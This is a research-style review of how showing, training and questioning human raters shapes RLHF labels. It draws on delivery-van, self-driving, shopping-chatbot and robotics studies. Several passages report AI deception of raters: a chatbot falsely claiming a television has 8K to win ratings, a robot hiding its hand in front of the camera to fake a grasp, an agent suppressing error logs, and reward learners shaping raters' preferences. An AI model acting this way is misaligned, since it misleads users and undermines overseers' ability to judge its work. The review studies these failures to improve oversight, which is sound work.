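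Cao and colleagues show an example comparison and report that in comparisons like it, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower total. The simulator's reward depends on how close the window handle is to its open position and how close the robot's hand is to the handle. It does not penalize awkward movement, so a segment with a high total could still look clumsy or indirect.

Cao and colleagues report this only as an observation. They do not say how often it happened, and they had no comparison group of raters who did not see the number. Their experiment compared two learning methods, so it does not show whether the display helped. The method that starts from an engineer's rough guess at the reward and uses human labels to learn a correction succeeded more often with 400 comparisons than a standard method did.

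In the delivery task, raters had learned a reward function, and the figures they saw agreed with it. Cao and colleagues instead gave their volunteers a task description and a short practice round, so the volunteers brought their own ideas about how a robot should move. Choices based on those ideas were errors if the goal was to match partial return under the simulator's reward, but they were the most useful labels in the set for learning what people value, because they contained something that the simulator's reward had left out.

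### The display needs the reward that the learner is looking for

A team has to know the reward function to show raters a segment's reward, and it also has to know the best possible behavior under that function to show the segment's regret. A team that knew both could train its agent directly and would not need raters.

An obvious way around this is to show raters the learner's current estimates. The learner would refit its reward function after each batch of labels and calculate new figures for the next batch. Neither Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tried this. One risk is that raters would adjust their answers to match a wrong estimate, and refitting to those answers would reinforce the error.

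A simple model shows when this would happen. Let $d$ be the true difference in reward between two segments and $\hat d$ the difference on the screen. Suppose that raters give the display a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and choose by the logistic rule as if the difference were $(1-w)d + w\hat d$. With enough new labels, the learner's next estimate equals that mixture, and its error is

$$(1-w)d + w\hat d - d = w(\hat d - d)$$

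Each round multiplies the error by $w$, so the error disappears after one round if raters ignore the display ($w = 0$) and never shrinks if they copy it ($w = 1$).

Suppose that, for the robot carrying a cup, the slow clip is truly better by 2 but the learner initially estimates that the fast clip is better by 2. With $w = 0.5$, the estimated advantage of the slow clip rises from −2 to 0, 1 and then 1.5 over three refits. With $w = 0.9$, the first refit raises it only to −1.6, and the learner does not rank the clips correctly until the seventh. In the first round with $w = 0.9$, raters would pick the fast clip 83 percent of the time, so the learner would seem to be doing well if it were judged by how well it predicted their labels.

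Nobody knows what $w$ would be in practice. The delivery experiment suggests that raters can rely heavily on a displayed figure, but those figures were correct and the raters had good reason to trust them. The window experiment suggests that people will disregard a displayed figure when they can see something wrong with the behavior. A test with deliberately wrong figures would help estimate $w$.

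The weight $w$ probably also varies with the question. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and a number next to each option is a strong cue. Where raters have no settled view, $w$ could be close to 1, and the learner's mistakes would be hardest to correct.

The post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* treats the influence of reward-learning systems on human preferences as a special case of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that determines its reward. If raters see estimates of each segment's reward or regret, such influence could arise without the system aiming for it, because the system would be refit to labels that the display had already shaped.

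Estimated regret would be riskier to display than estimated partial return, because every regret figure depends on which behavior is best, and a small error in the reward can change that. If the learner overestimated the reward of every step by 2, driving forever would look best, and the screen would show an enormous opportunity cost for reaching the destination. Partial returns with the same error would still rank segments of equal length correctly.

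A project could limit self-confirmation by asking raters for a label first, then showing them the estimate and letting them revise the label. It could also hide the estimate on a random share of pairs and estimate $w$ from how choices differ with and without it. Neither precaution removes the underlying conflict, which is that the more raters rely on the display, the better their answers fit the target model and the less they can correct mistakes in the estimate. Displays that contain no reward estimate, such as a view of what happened after the clip ended, avoid this conflict.

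## Showing raters later outcomes and what the agent can do

Showing raters what happened after a clip ended gives them information without telling them which behavior to prefer. They need it because a short clip rarely shows enough to decide which behavior is better. If a clip stops while a car is pulling out to overtake, the rater has to guess whether the car gets back into its lane, and the label then depends partly on that guess.

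In Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return model, a segment's score includes the value of the future that the rater expects to follow it. Suppose two segments contain the same reward and lead to equally good futures, but the rater wrongly thinks the first one's future is better by 2. The rater then picks the first segment 88 percent of the time, and a learner that doesn't account for the mistake will probably assign extra reward to something in that segment.

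Marklund and Van Roy estimate such mistakes instead of correcting the rater. They simulated two raters on a 5-by-5 grid who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range, and more when the expected future weighed more heavily in the choice. If raters compare only segments that end in the same state, their guesses about the future don't affect the choice, because both scores include the same expected future. That is easy to arrange on a grid, but two conversations almost never end in the same state.

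### What raters expect of the agent

A forecast also depends on who will be acting. The regret model assumes that raters measure every action against the best possible behavior. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this with whatever behavior the rater expects of the agent, which they write as a policy $\pi_{\text{belief}}$. Their belief-based preference model is the usual logistic curve, with $f$ set to

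$$f(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \big[\, Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t) \,\big]$$

Here $Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a)$ is the total reward the rater expects if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as the rater imagines. $V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s)$ is the total the rater expects if the agent behaves that way from the start. The discount rate $\gamma$ shrinks later terms, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the rater chooses. If the rater imagines a perfect agent, this model becomes the regret model.

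In the main example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that steers imprecisely may go over the edge while following that road, or soon after the clip shown to the rater ends. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road, and training on that preference can produce a car that falls off the cliff.

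In a second example, a safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky one takes the agent to a state where it must choose between winning and losing. Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. A rater who expects a perfect agent will label the risky action as better, because a perfect agent always wins. But if the trained agent will choose wrongly 60 percent of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and learning from the label makes the agent worse. A rater who is too pessimistic about a capable agent makes the opposite mistake and labels the safe action as better, so the agent misses a win it could have had.

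Dandekar and colleagues call a rater's belief about the agent's abilities ideal if the resulting labels lead to the best policy that training on the given pairs can produce. Raters should assume the agent is perfect when error-free labels are unlimited and the agent can carry out any policy, but often not when labels are few, the agent's motors are noisy or the model is weak.

### How much a mistaken belief can cost

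Their theorem covers raters who compare single steps without error and an agent that stores a separate choice for each state and obeys every label. Suppose that the rater's belief about one action in one state differs from the ideal belief by $\delta$. Write $J^*$ for the expected return of the policy that ideal labels would produce and $J^\delta$ for the return of the one that the rater's labels produce. Then

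$$J^{\delta} \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The trained agent takes whichever action the rater believes is best. An error of $\delta$ can change that action only if the right action was better by less than $\delta$, so each wrong choice loses at most $\delta$. This assumes that the ideal belief accurately estimates what the best trained policy achieves. In the worst case, the agent faces the same choice at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 2$, the total loss is at most 20. If the state where the agent makes this choice accounts for only a tenth of its discounted time, a refined version of the bound lowers this to 2.

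For several errors, Dandekar and colleagues give the same formula with the largest $\delta$. The formula holds if the errors are in different states, but two errors in the same state can combine. Suppose the better action is worth 10 but the rater thinks it is worth 9, while the worse action is worth 8.2 but the rater thinks it is worth 9.1. Neither error exceeds 1, yet each wrong choice loses 1.8 in value. The safe figure for the general case is therefore twice as large. The theorem also excludes neural networks, in which a mistaken label about one state can change behavior in others.

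To test beliefs about a limited agent, the researchers simulated raters and an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with two cliff cells between the start and the goal. The agent moved at random on a fixed share of its steps, and the raters assumed a share that was sometimes wrong. The average returns after training were:

| Random moves that raters assumed | Agent: none | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
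|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. For the two clumsiest agents, raters who assumed perfection taught the agent to walk close to the cliffs, and it often fell. Correcting this belief gained only 1.1 points for the agent that moved at random half the time, and 0.4 points, with overlapping error ranges, for the one that did so 30 percent of the time. Underestimating the perfect agent by just 10 percentage points lowered its result by 4.4 points, so in this grid at least, underestimating a good agent did more harm than overestimating a clumsy one.

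### One video before the comparisons

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real raters' beliefs affect their labels. They recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car and assigned them at random to three groups. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third, a control group, saw no video.

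Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, one car overtook a slow driver while the other waited behind. Raters marked how strongly they preferred one clip and how confident they were.

Attention checks, such as a pair in which one car ran a red light, reduced the sample to 146. The researchers dropped eight more at random to leave 46 in each group. They then averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence. Raters who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, which measures how far two groups' answers separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.31, which the researchers call a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from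 the control group.

This is reasonable evidence that a single video can shift labels, but the comparison is between two extremes. The confidence filter is a weakness, because the videos may have changed which answers people felt sure about. The shift may also have come from a general worry about accidents rather than beliefs about this car. The researchers asked raters which skills the car still needed to learn and had the language model GPT-4 score the replies, which were more negative after the crashes, but either explanation might account for that. Nobody trained a car on the human labels, so the study does not show whether better-informed raters would have produced a better driver.

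The researchers recommend showing raters what the agent does. A team could tell raters about known limits, such as an unusually wide turning circle. It could also alternate between training and labeling, and show clips of the current policy before each batch of labels. The researchers want these clips to be representative because hiding the agent's failures would manipulate the raters.

The second recommendation has a problem because the ideal belief is about the agent after training, and an early policy usually performs worse. Raters who watch the early policy crash may favor more caution than the trained agent needs, which is the mistake that did the most harm in the grid. Telling raters how quickly the agent has been improving might help, though Dandekar and colleagues did not test this.

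### Letting raters see the consequences

A more specific display shows what the compared behaviors led to. This is simple for code, because a rater can run it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, describe a platform that runs programs written by two language models side by side and lets people use the results before voting. In one example, two photo gallery programs look equally plausible as text, but only one displays properly. The researchers analyzed 4,731 votes but excluded conversations in which no code ran, so those votes cannot show how often running a program changed someone's mind.

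In a conversation, the rater can take the next turn before judging. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters undervalue clarifying questions because a question looks incomplete next to a confident answer. In their procedure, the rater answers the question, sees the model's next reply and only then judges. Models trained on these labels scored 4 to 5 percent higher on a measure of correct answers than models trained on ordinary labels. The raters were simulated from existing question-and-answer data. With real raters, the method would not need to forecast the next turns, because the rater and the model would produce them. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) uses a simulated user and an automated evaluator to look several turns ahead for each candidate reply.

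Many consequences take too long to wait for, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating them. It concentrates on cases where the agent can influence the rater's forecast. For example, a shopper asks a chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that one of them does, the shopper is pleased, gives a good rating, and only later discovers the error. Ordinary RLHF therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

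In their method, hindsight simulation, the shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the shopper's requirement. The rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation. If the world model has no access to the conversation, the chatbot cannot make the simulated outcome look better by talking persuasively.

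The simulation has to run for enough steps. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of the per-step reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 9 for $N = 0$ and about 1.1 for $N = 20$.

They trained chatbots with and without hindsight on 10,000 comparisons per task, labeled by a language model playing the shopper. They scored the shopper's true utility as −1 if the purchase failed the requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and otherwise the cheapest qualifying price divided by the price paid. One chatbot trained on immediate judgments reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its shoppers' true utility averaged −0.71. Training with hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

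As a check on the simulated shopper, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. If the true rate of agreement were 74 percent, all ten would still match about 5 percent of the time.

In the final evaluation, 200 real people each shopped with one of two chatbots, rated it, learned whether the item they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

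| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The most useful result for changing how people judge is that the same people's ratings of the same conversations fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once they knew one more fact. The first ratings were almost no help in telling which chatbot was better. The study did not test training on people's hindsight labels.

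### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues also replaced their 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, so a mediocre simulator was good enough for this task. But checking whether a television has a certain feature is easy, and they expect multi-stage processes to need more elaborate simulation.

Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation stops the chatbot from using persuasive claims to improve the predicted outcome, but the simulator's consistent errors still affect the labels. If a simulator wrongly predicted that every cheap television would break within a year, raters would give lower ratings to honest recommendations of cheap televisions, and the chatbot would learn to steer shoppers toward expensive ones.

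Simulated outcomes can also mislead raters when a large loss is rare. Suppose a piece of advice gains the user 1 unit in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses them 10,000 in the remaining case. On average it loses about 9, so giving no advice, worth 0, is better. But a rater who sees one simulated outcome per comparison will nearly always see the gain and will pick the advice 73 percent of the time. The learner will then estimate the advice's value at about 1. Showing several outcomes at once would not reliably reveal such a rare loss either, so the display would have to state the risk.

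A simulated outcome also corrects only the rater's beliefs about what it shows. In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one at $950 and left out another at $770 that also had adjustable racks. The outcome confirmed that the purchase met the requirement, but nothing on the screen showed the cheaper machine.

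### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can misjudge the segment itself as well as what follows it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

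Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The rater in their model sees observations, forms beliefs about what produced them, and compares the returns expected under those beliefs. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks a log without errors has a 10 percent chance of hiding a failure values it at −0.6 and prefers it to a visible failure 99 percent of the time. A rater who knew that the agent had hidden a failure would prefer it only 27 percent of the time. The agent learns to hide errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83 percent.

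Too much suspicion also does harm. If raters assume that the agent skipped any step missing from the log, the agent learns to fill the log with detail they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. They prove that when the observation depends only on what happened and not on chance, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show at least one of these problems, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse to them.

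A learner could in principle account for what raters believe. Lang and colleagues gave a learner the exact beliefs of a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The learner found the best policy in three of them, though one of those successes was luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the learner could not infer from the rater's labels how much the rater minded the suppression. Showing raters the command the agent ran would have made this possible.

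Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the approach less demanding by describing raters' beliefs as a short list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", instead of a probability for every possible sequence of events. If raters approve of the misplaced robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, the learner can attribute their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate what raters believe. Their work is theoretical, and it matters most where people could not understand the full facts even if they were shown them.

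### Which displays bring raters closer to the learner's model

| Display | Belief it can correct | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cues, fuller logs | What happened in the segment | Something important stays out of view |
| Running code, taking the next turn | What this behavior leads to | One run or reply may be unusual |
| Simulated outcome | What this behavior leads to | The simulator has consistent errors |
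| Clips of the agent | How well the agent will act later | The clips are selective or out of date |

Partial return, regret and change in expected return all assume that the rater knows what happened in the segment, so better cues and logs should make raters' answers fit any of these models better. The effect of showing later outcomes depends on whether the learner's segment includes them. If the learner still adds up only the rewards in the original segment, the answers of raters who have seen later outcomes will fit partial return worse, because these raters count rewards that the learner leaves out. Extending the learner's segment to include the later outcomes fixes this and, in tasks without chance events, can also remove the difference between partial return and regret.

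Showing raters clips of the agent can improve the trained policy but make their answers fit the regret model less closely. A rater who has watched the car steer badly will prefer the long road. A learner that assumes raters have a perfect driver in mind will infer that they dislike the cliff road itself, and a later car that steers well would needlessly avoid this shorter route. A team that informs raters about the agent's limits needs a learner that accounts for those limits too.

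## Training raters to calculate and apply a rule

A team can teach raters to calculate the figure for each segment themselves instead of displaying it. The team then needs known rewards only for the task used in training, and raters can go on to label a different task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In both, raters learned the same rule on practice maps of the delivery task. They then applied it to another map of the same task in one experiment, and to a new task with different rewards in the other.

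### The lesson

Every rater learned how the delivery task works and drove the van on practice maps while the screen showed the partial return, labeled "score so far". The control group received no further training.

Raters in the partial return group also learned to calculate the score so far. They worked it out for three paths and received feedback on their answers. Next came three rounds of six practice pairs:

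1. Raters chose between the paths without instructions.
2. The researchers told them to pick the path with the higher score so far and walked them through an example. Raters then labeled six more pairs, learning after each whether they were right and why.
3. The researchers told them how not to choose. For example, raters should not pick a path because the van looked likely to score more later. They labeled the last six pairs, again with feedback.

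The regret group worked through the same practice pairs but had a harder calculation to learn. Raters added the "biggest possible score increase", which is the best value reachable from the end of the path, to the score so far to get the "biggest possible final score". They practiced calculating the increase and the final score on three paths each. They were warned not to pick a path merely because it had the higher score so far. They didn't have to learn the value of the starting position, because both paths in a pair began in the same place and that value cancels.

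In the coin example, the right answer is segment B for the partial return group, because it has the higher score so far, and segment A for the regret group, because its highest possible final score is greater. The researchers deliberately included practice pairs like this, where the two rules disagree.

Each rater then tried out the main map and labeled 50 pairs of paths on it, with no figures and no feedback. The question also differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered a similar question about the biggest possible final score. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the lesson, the question or both. For partial return, the researchers could have separated the two effects by asking a fourth, untrained group the same question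 as the trained one. Untrained raters could have answered it, since the control raters already knew what "score so far" meant.

### How the labels changed

Each group had ten raters, and all three groups labeled the same 500 pairs. Noiseless accuracy rose for both target models:

| Target model | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |

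The cross-entropy loss also fell for both partial return and regret. Trained raters were more decisive, answering "can't tell" 3 times in the partial return group and 9 in the regret group, compared with 27 in the control group.

The trained groups reached almost the same accuracy as the raters who had seen the true figures in the display experiment, although the two experiments used different pairs. Partial return training also seems to have changed how people chose, not only how well they knew the rewards. It made their labels fit the regret model worse than the control group's did, and the van's prospects influenced their choices much less.

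About a quarter of the labels still broke the rule, even though the lesson had taught raters that the path with the higher score is always better. Regret raters could easily misjudge the best route. Partial return raters only had to add three small numbers, so calculation errors explain their labels less convincingly. Some may have picked a favorite when the scores were tied, or slipped back into looking ahead.

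Practice results did not predict who would follow the rule. In the regret group, agreement with the rule in the last practice round correlated at −0.14 with agreement in the main task, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten people. In the partial return group, all ten raters had the same practice score, so the correlation is undefined.

### Better labels without better rewards

Training raters to compare behaviors by regret improved the learned rewards. A learner that assumed regret reached near-optimal driving more often with the trained raters' labels than with the control group's.

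The learner that assumed partial return often failed to reach near-optimal driving, even with labels from raters taught exactly that rule. In the first version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noted that with larger training sets, this learner did better on labels from raters trained to use regret. Those labels produced better rewards even though they fit the learner's preference model less well.

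The researchers attribute this result to the pairs rather than the raters. To detect a constant added to every step's reward, a learner that assumes partial return needs pairs in which one path ends early. They had chosen many such pairs by hand for the display experiment. For the training experiment, they generated paths from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had one path that ended early.

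To test this diagnosis, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs to each group's data. In each added pair, one path reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still going after three. The researchers generated the labels for these pairs from the partial return model and the true rewards instead of collecting them from people. With the added pairs, the partial return learner reached near-optimal driving more often for all three groups and at every training set size. The regret learner, which does not have this problem, performed about as well as before.

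This is good evidence that the missing pairs were at least part of the problem. It is not evidence that the training helped, since the control group's labels also led to better rewards after the repair. The added labels also contained information from the true reward function, which a real project would not have. A more realistic test would ask the trained raters to label those 50 pairs themselves. A team that trains raters to judge by partial return also has to choose suitable pairs, because training can't supply information that the pairs lack.

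Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all of the training interventions led to better-aligned rewards, but their summary table shows the opposite result for partial return. A note in the table attributes this to the constant-shift problem.

### Applying the rule in a new task

The second experiment was a more realistic test, checking whether a rule learned in one task carries over to another. New raters took the same lesson in the delivery task. They then learned a space task, in which a ship travels to Earth, and labeled 50 pairs of the ship's paths. The control group learned both tasks but was not taught any rule.

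| What the vehicle meets | Delivery task | Space task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cell | −1 | −5 |
| Costly cell (brick or asteroid field) | −2 | −15 |
| Coin or gold nugget | +1 | +3 |
| Roadblock or space junk | −1 | −1 |
| Destination | +50 | +50 |
| Hazard that ends the episode | −50 | −100 |

The partial return rule carried over well. Noiseless accuracy was 60.0 percent in the control group and 86.3 percent in the trained group, which is higher than in the task where raters had learned the rule. The larger penalties may have made it easier to see which path had lost more. The regret rule did not carry over, with accuracy of 72.9 percent in the control group and 72.6 percent in the trained group.

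The learned rewards improved in both cases. With partial return, the learner succeeded here after failing in the delivery task, perhaps partly because of the size of the penalties. In the delivery task, a learner that overestimates every step by slightly more than 0.5 points will prefer circling over a coin to arriving. In the space task, it has to overestimate every step by more than 3.5 points before circling over a gold nugget looks worthwhile.

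The improvement for regret is harder to explain, because the labels did not fit the regret model any better. The trained raters may have made their mistakes on less important pairs, which an average over all labels would not show. But, as in the display experiment, the researchers did not test the difference in rewards statistically, and here each group's labels came from only ten people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the result as a sign that training in one task can improve rewards in another, but without a better fit in the labels, chance is at least as good an explanation.

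The space task is also a fairly easy test, because it is another grid with a destination, a hazard and things to collect, and raters again learned every reward as a number. Someone comparing two clips of a robot folding laundry has no such numbers to add up. A rater who had mastered "score so far" might still know to count only what happens in the clip, but neither experiment tested whether people can apply the rule when they haven't been given the rewards as numbers.

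### Fatigue and other explanations

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. Its raters had to learn one task, a demanding calculation and then a second task before they labeled anything. In a survey afterward, raters answered on scales from 1 to 7:

| Question | Partial return group | Regret group |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult was it to focus? (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
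| How good are you at determining the figure? (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Neither question showed a significant difference in the earlier experiment, where regret training had worked. Unwillingness seems an unlikely cause, since the regret group reported agreeing with its rule more often than the partial return group did.

The answers about ability are more convincing than the answers about focus. A score of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so by their own account these raters were hardly exhausted. They were less sure that they could do the calculation, because they had to find the best route on an unfamiliar map with unfamiliar penalties, which would be hard even for a well-rested rater. To tell fatigue from difficulty, researchers could check whether conformance declines over the 50 comparisons, or let some raters label the following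 day.

The researchers also argue that there was less room for improvement because untrained raters already lean toward regret. By cross-entropy loss, the control group's labels fitted regret better than the trained group's labels fitted partial return. By noiseless accuracy, the control group's labels fitted worse, at 72.9 percent against 86.3 percent for the trained group. About 27 percent of the control group's labels contradicted the regret rule, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

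Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose training raters' intuition instead of calculation, and refer to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Untrained raters follow regret reasonably well without arithmetic, so making them calculate may replace a quick judgment that mostly works with a slow one that often goes wrong. The researchers have not tested the idea. One version would keep the practice pairs and feedback but drop the calculation exercises, so that raters learned to recognize good decisions from examples.

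A shorter lesson would also be cheaper. Raters who learned no rule finished in about half the time. The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour, so they paid $7.50 per session in the training experiment and $3.75 in a later experiment without a lesson. At 50 labels per session, that is 15 cents per label with the lesson and 7.5 cents without it. The extra cost per label would be much smaller if raters labeled thousands of pairs after one lesson, provided they still remembered the rule.

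### Ten raters and five hundred labels

The statistical tests again treat labels as independent, although the 500 labels in a group come from only ten people. A rater who misunderstands the rule will get many labels wrong in the same way. A standard correction divides the number of labels by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of labels per rater, about 49, and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is 3.4, so 491 labels give about as much information as 144 independent ones.

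The true correlation is unknown, but it is possible to see how much the conclusions depend on it. Applying the correction to the accuracies from the first training experiment gives these approximate p-values:

| Correlation within a rater | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.34 |

The effect of partial return training is large enough to remain significant after any of these corrections, and it is even larger in the space task. The gain in accuracy from regret training is no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level with a correlation of just 0.01. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0025 for that gain, but their percentages and label counts give about 0.02 even with independent labels.) Their paired test on the loss may be more sensitive than a comparison of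 accuracies, but it has the same weakness.

The experiment's design allows a better test. Whenever the researchers excluded a rater, they gave the same 50 pairs to a replacement, so every set of pairs has one rater in each group. Researchers could count the sets, out of ten, in which the trained rater followed the rule more closely. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.002 for all ten sets, 0.02 for nine and 0.11 for eight.

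The researchers took the number of pairs from the display experiment, where they had looked for the smallest set of labels that reliably distinguished the groups. Those labels came from dozens of people per group. The same number of labels from ten people carries less information, so the training experiment was probably too small.

A further problem is that the researchers excluded people after the training, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining raters are comparable. They removed 9 of 19 recruits from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group for poor understanding or inattention. The control group therefore contains roughly the better half of its recruits, while the regret group contains nearly everyone. If people who understand the task better also judge more by regret, this would make regret training look less effective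 than it was. Learning to find the best route may also have taught people the task itself, which would be a useful side effect but is different from adopting a rule. The comparison between the partial return and control groups is less worrying because both lost the same share of people.

### What robotics researchers learned about training teachers

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments yet. But robotics researchers have been trying since at least 2010 to train people to give robots better data, and some of their studies followed participants for longer.

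That year, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, compared ordinary people with an ideal teacher. Participants taught a robot a simple concept, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle on top of a square. The ideal teacher needs five examples: a house, then another house that differs in every irrelevant way, then three objects that each lack one required feature. Only 2 of 24 uninstructed people changed every irrelevant feature in a single example. In a second experiment, people who had been told the strategy could teach much faster, though they still found choosing good counterexamples less intuitive. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, reported that feedback improved people's teaching efficiency by about 169 to 180 percent over unguided teaching.

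Improvement during guidance does not always last. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), participants saw a score for each demonstration they gave, but once the score was gone, they had not improved significantly more than people who had never seen it.

The closest parallel to rater training is an experiment by Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*. Twenty novices, half of them in a control group, used a slider to reward a robot arm's movements. The trained group saw the ideal reward next to their own and worked through exercises that each isolated one influence on the reward, such as the distance to the target. When they then rewarded the practiced skill without this guidance, their rewards had 83 percent less error than before training, and the robot's path error fell by 89 percent. On a skill they had not practiced, the error in their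 rewards fell by 64 percent, but the robot did not clearly benefit, as with partial return in the delivery task. Its path error fell by 70 percent on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several ways of performing the unpracticed skill earned the same total reward, so better rewards did not reliably lead to the intended movement.

These novices learned the designers' reward function. It penalized large movements, so the lowest reward in one exercise went to a large movement that reached the target exactly, which most people would probably have rewarded generously. Teaching people the designers' reward function is fine when the designers know what they want. But rater training for RLHF is meant to leave people's values unchanged, and scoring people against a known reward function does not test whether it does.

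The strongest evidence that such training lasts comes from Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. They trained ten novices to demonstrate grasping in a way that a robot could learn from, using cues in a headset for path, grip and speed. Ten others practiced just as much without the cues. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without any cues, and the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's data. The policies' success rates were:

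| Task | Trained teachers | Control teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced object, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Practiced object, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Different object, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Picking and placing two objects in order | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

These results are much more reliable than those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, although the groups were no larger. The control group had the same amount of practice, and the tests compared people instead of individual demonstrations. Right after training, every trained teacher's robot did better than every control teacher's in all three tasks.

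Demonstrating a grasp is a physical skill, so people may retain it longer than a rule for comparing clips. It is also much easier to check, because researchers can see whether the robot lifts the object, regardless of what the teacher was taught. A rater's labels are harder to check because they are often the only evidence of what the robot should do.

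## Rewording the question raters are asked

Rewriting the question on the labeling screen is the cheapest way to change how raters choose. It requires no lesson or knowledge of the true reward function, and it doesn't raise the cost of a label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it partly because some preference models are hard to teach. Raters can learn to add up a van's score, but few people could work out the partial return of a chatbot's answer.

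### Choosing the words

The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", which the researchers chose because it seemed unlikely to push raters toward any rule. They wrote three other questions, each aimed at a different target model:

| Question | Target model | What raters should consider |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Only the reward within the segment |
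| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | How far the segment falls short of the best decisions |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | The reward within the segment and where the vehicle ends up |

The researchers picked the first two questions by vote. They proposed questions, the first author shortlisted three for each target, and everyone ranked them. The decision-making question won with 80 percent and the immediate-outcomes question with 60 percent. The researchers chose the wording they expected to work, but raters may read it differently.

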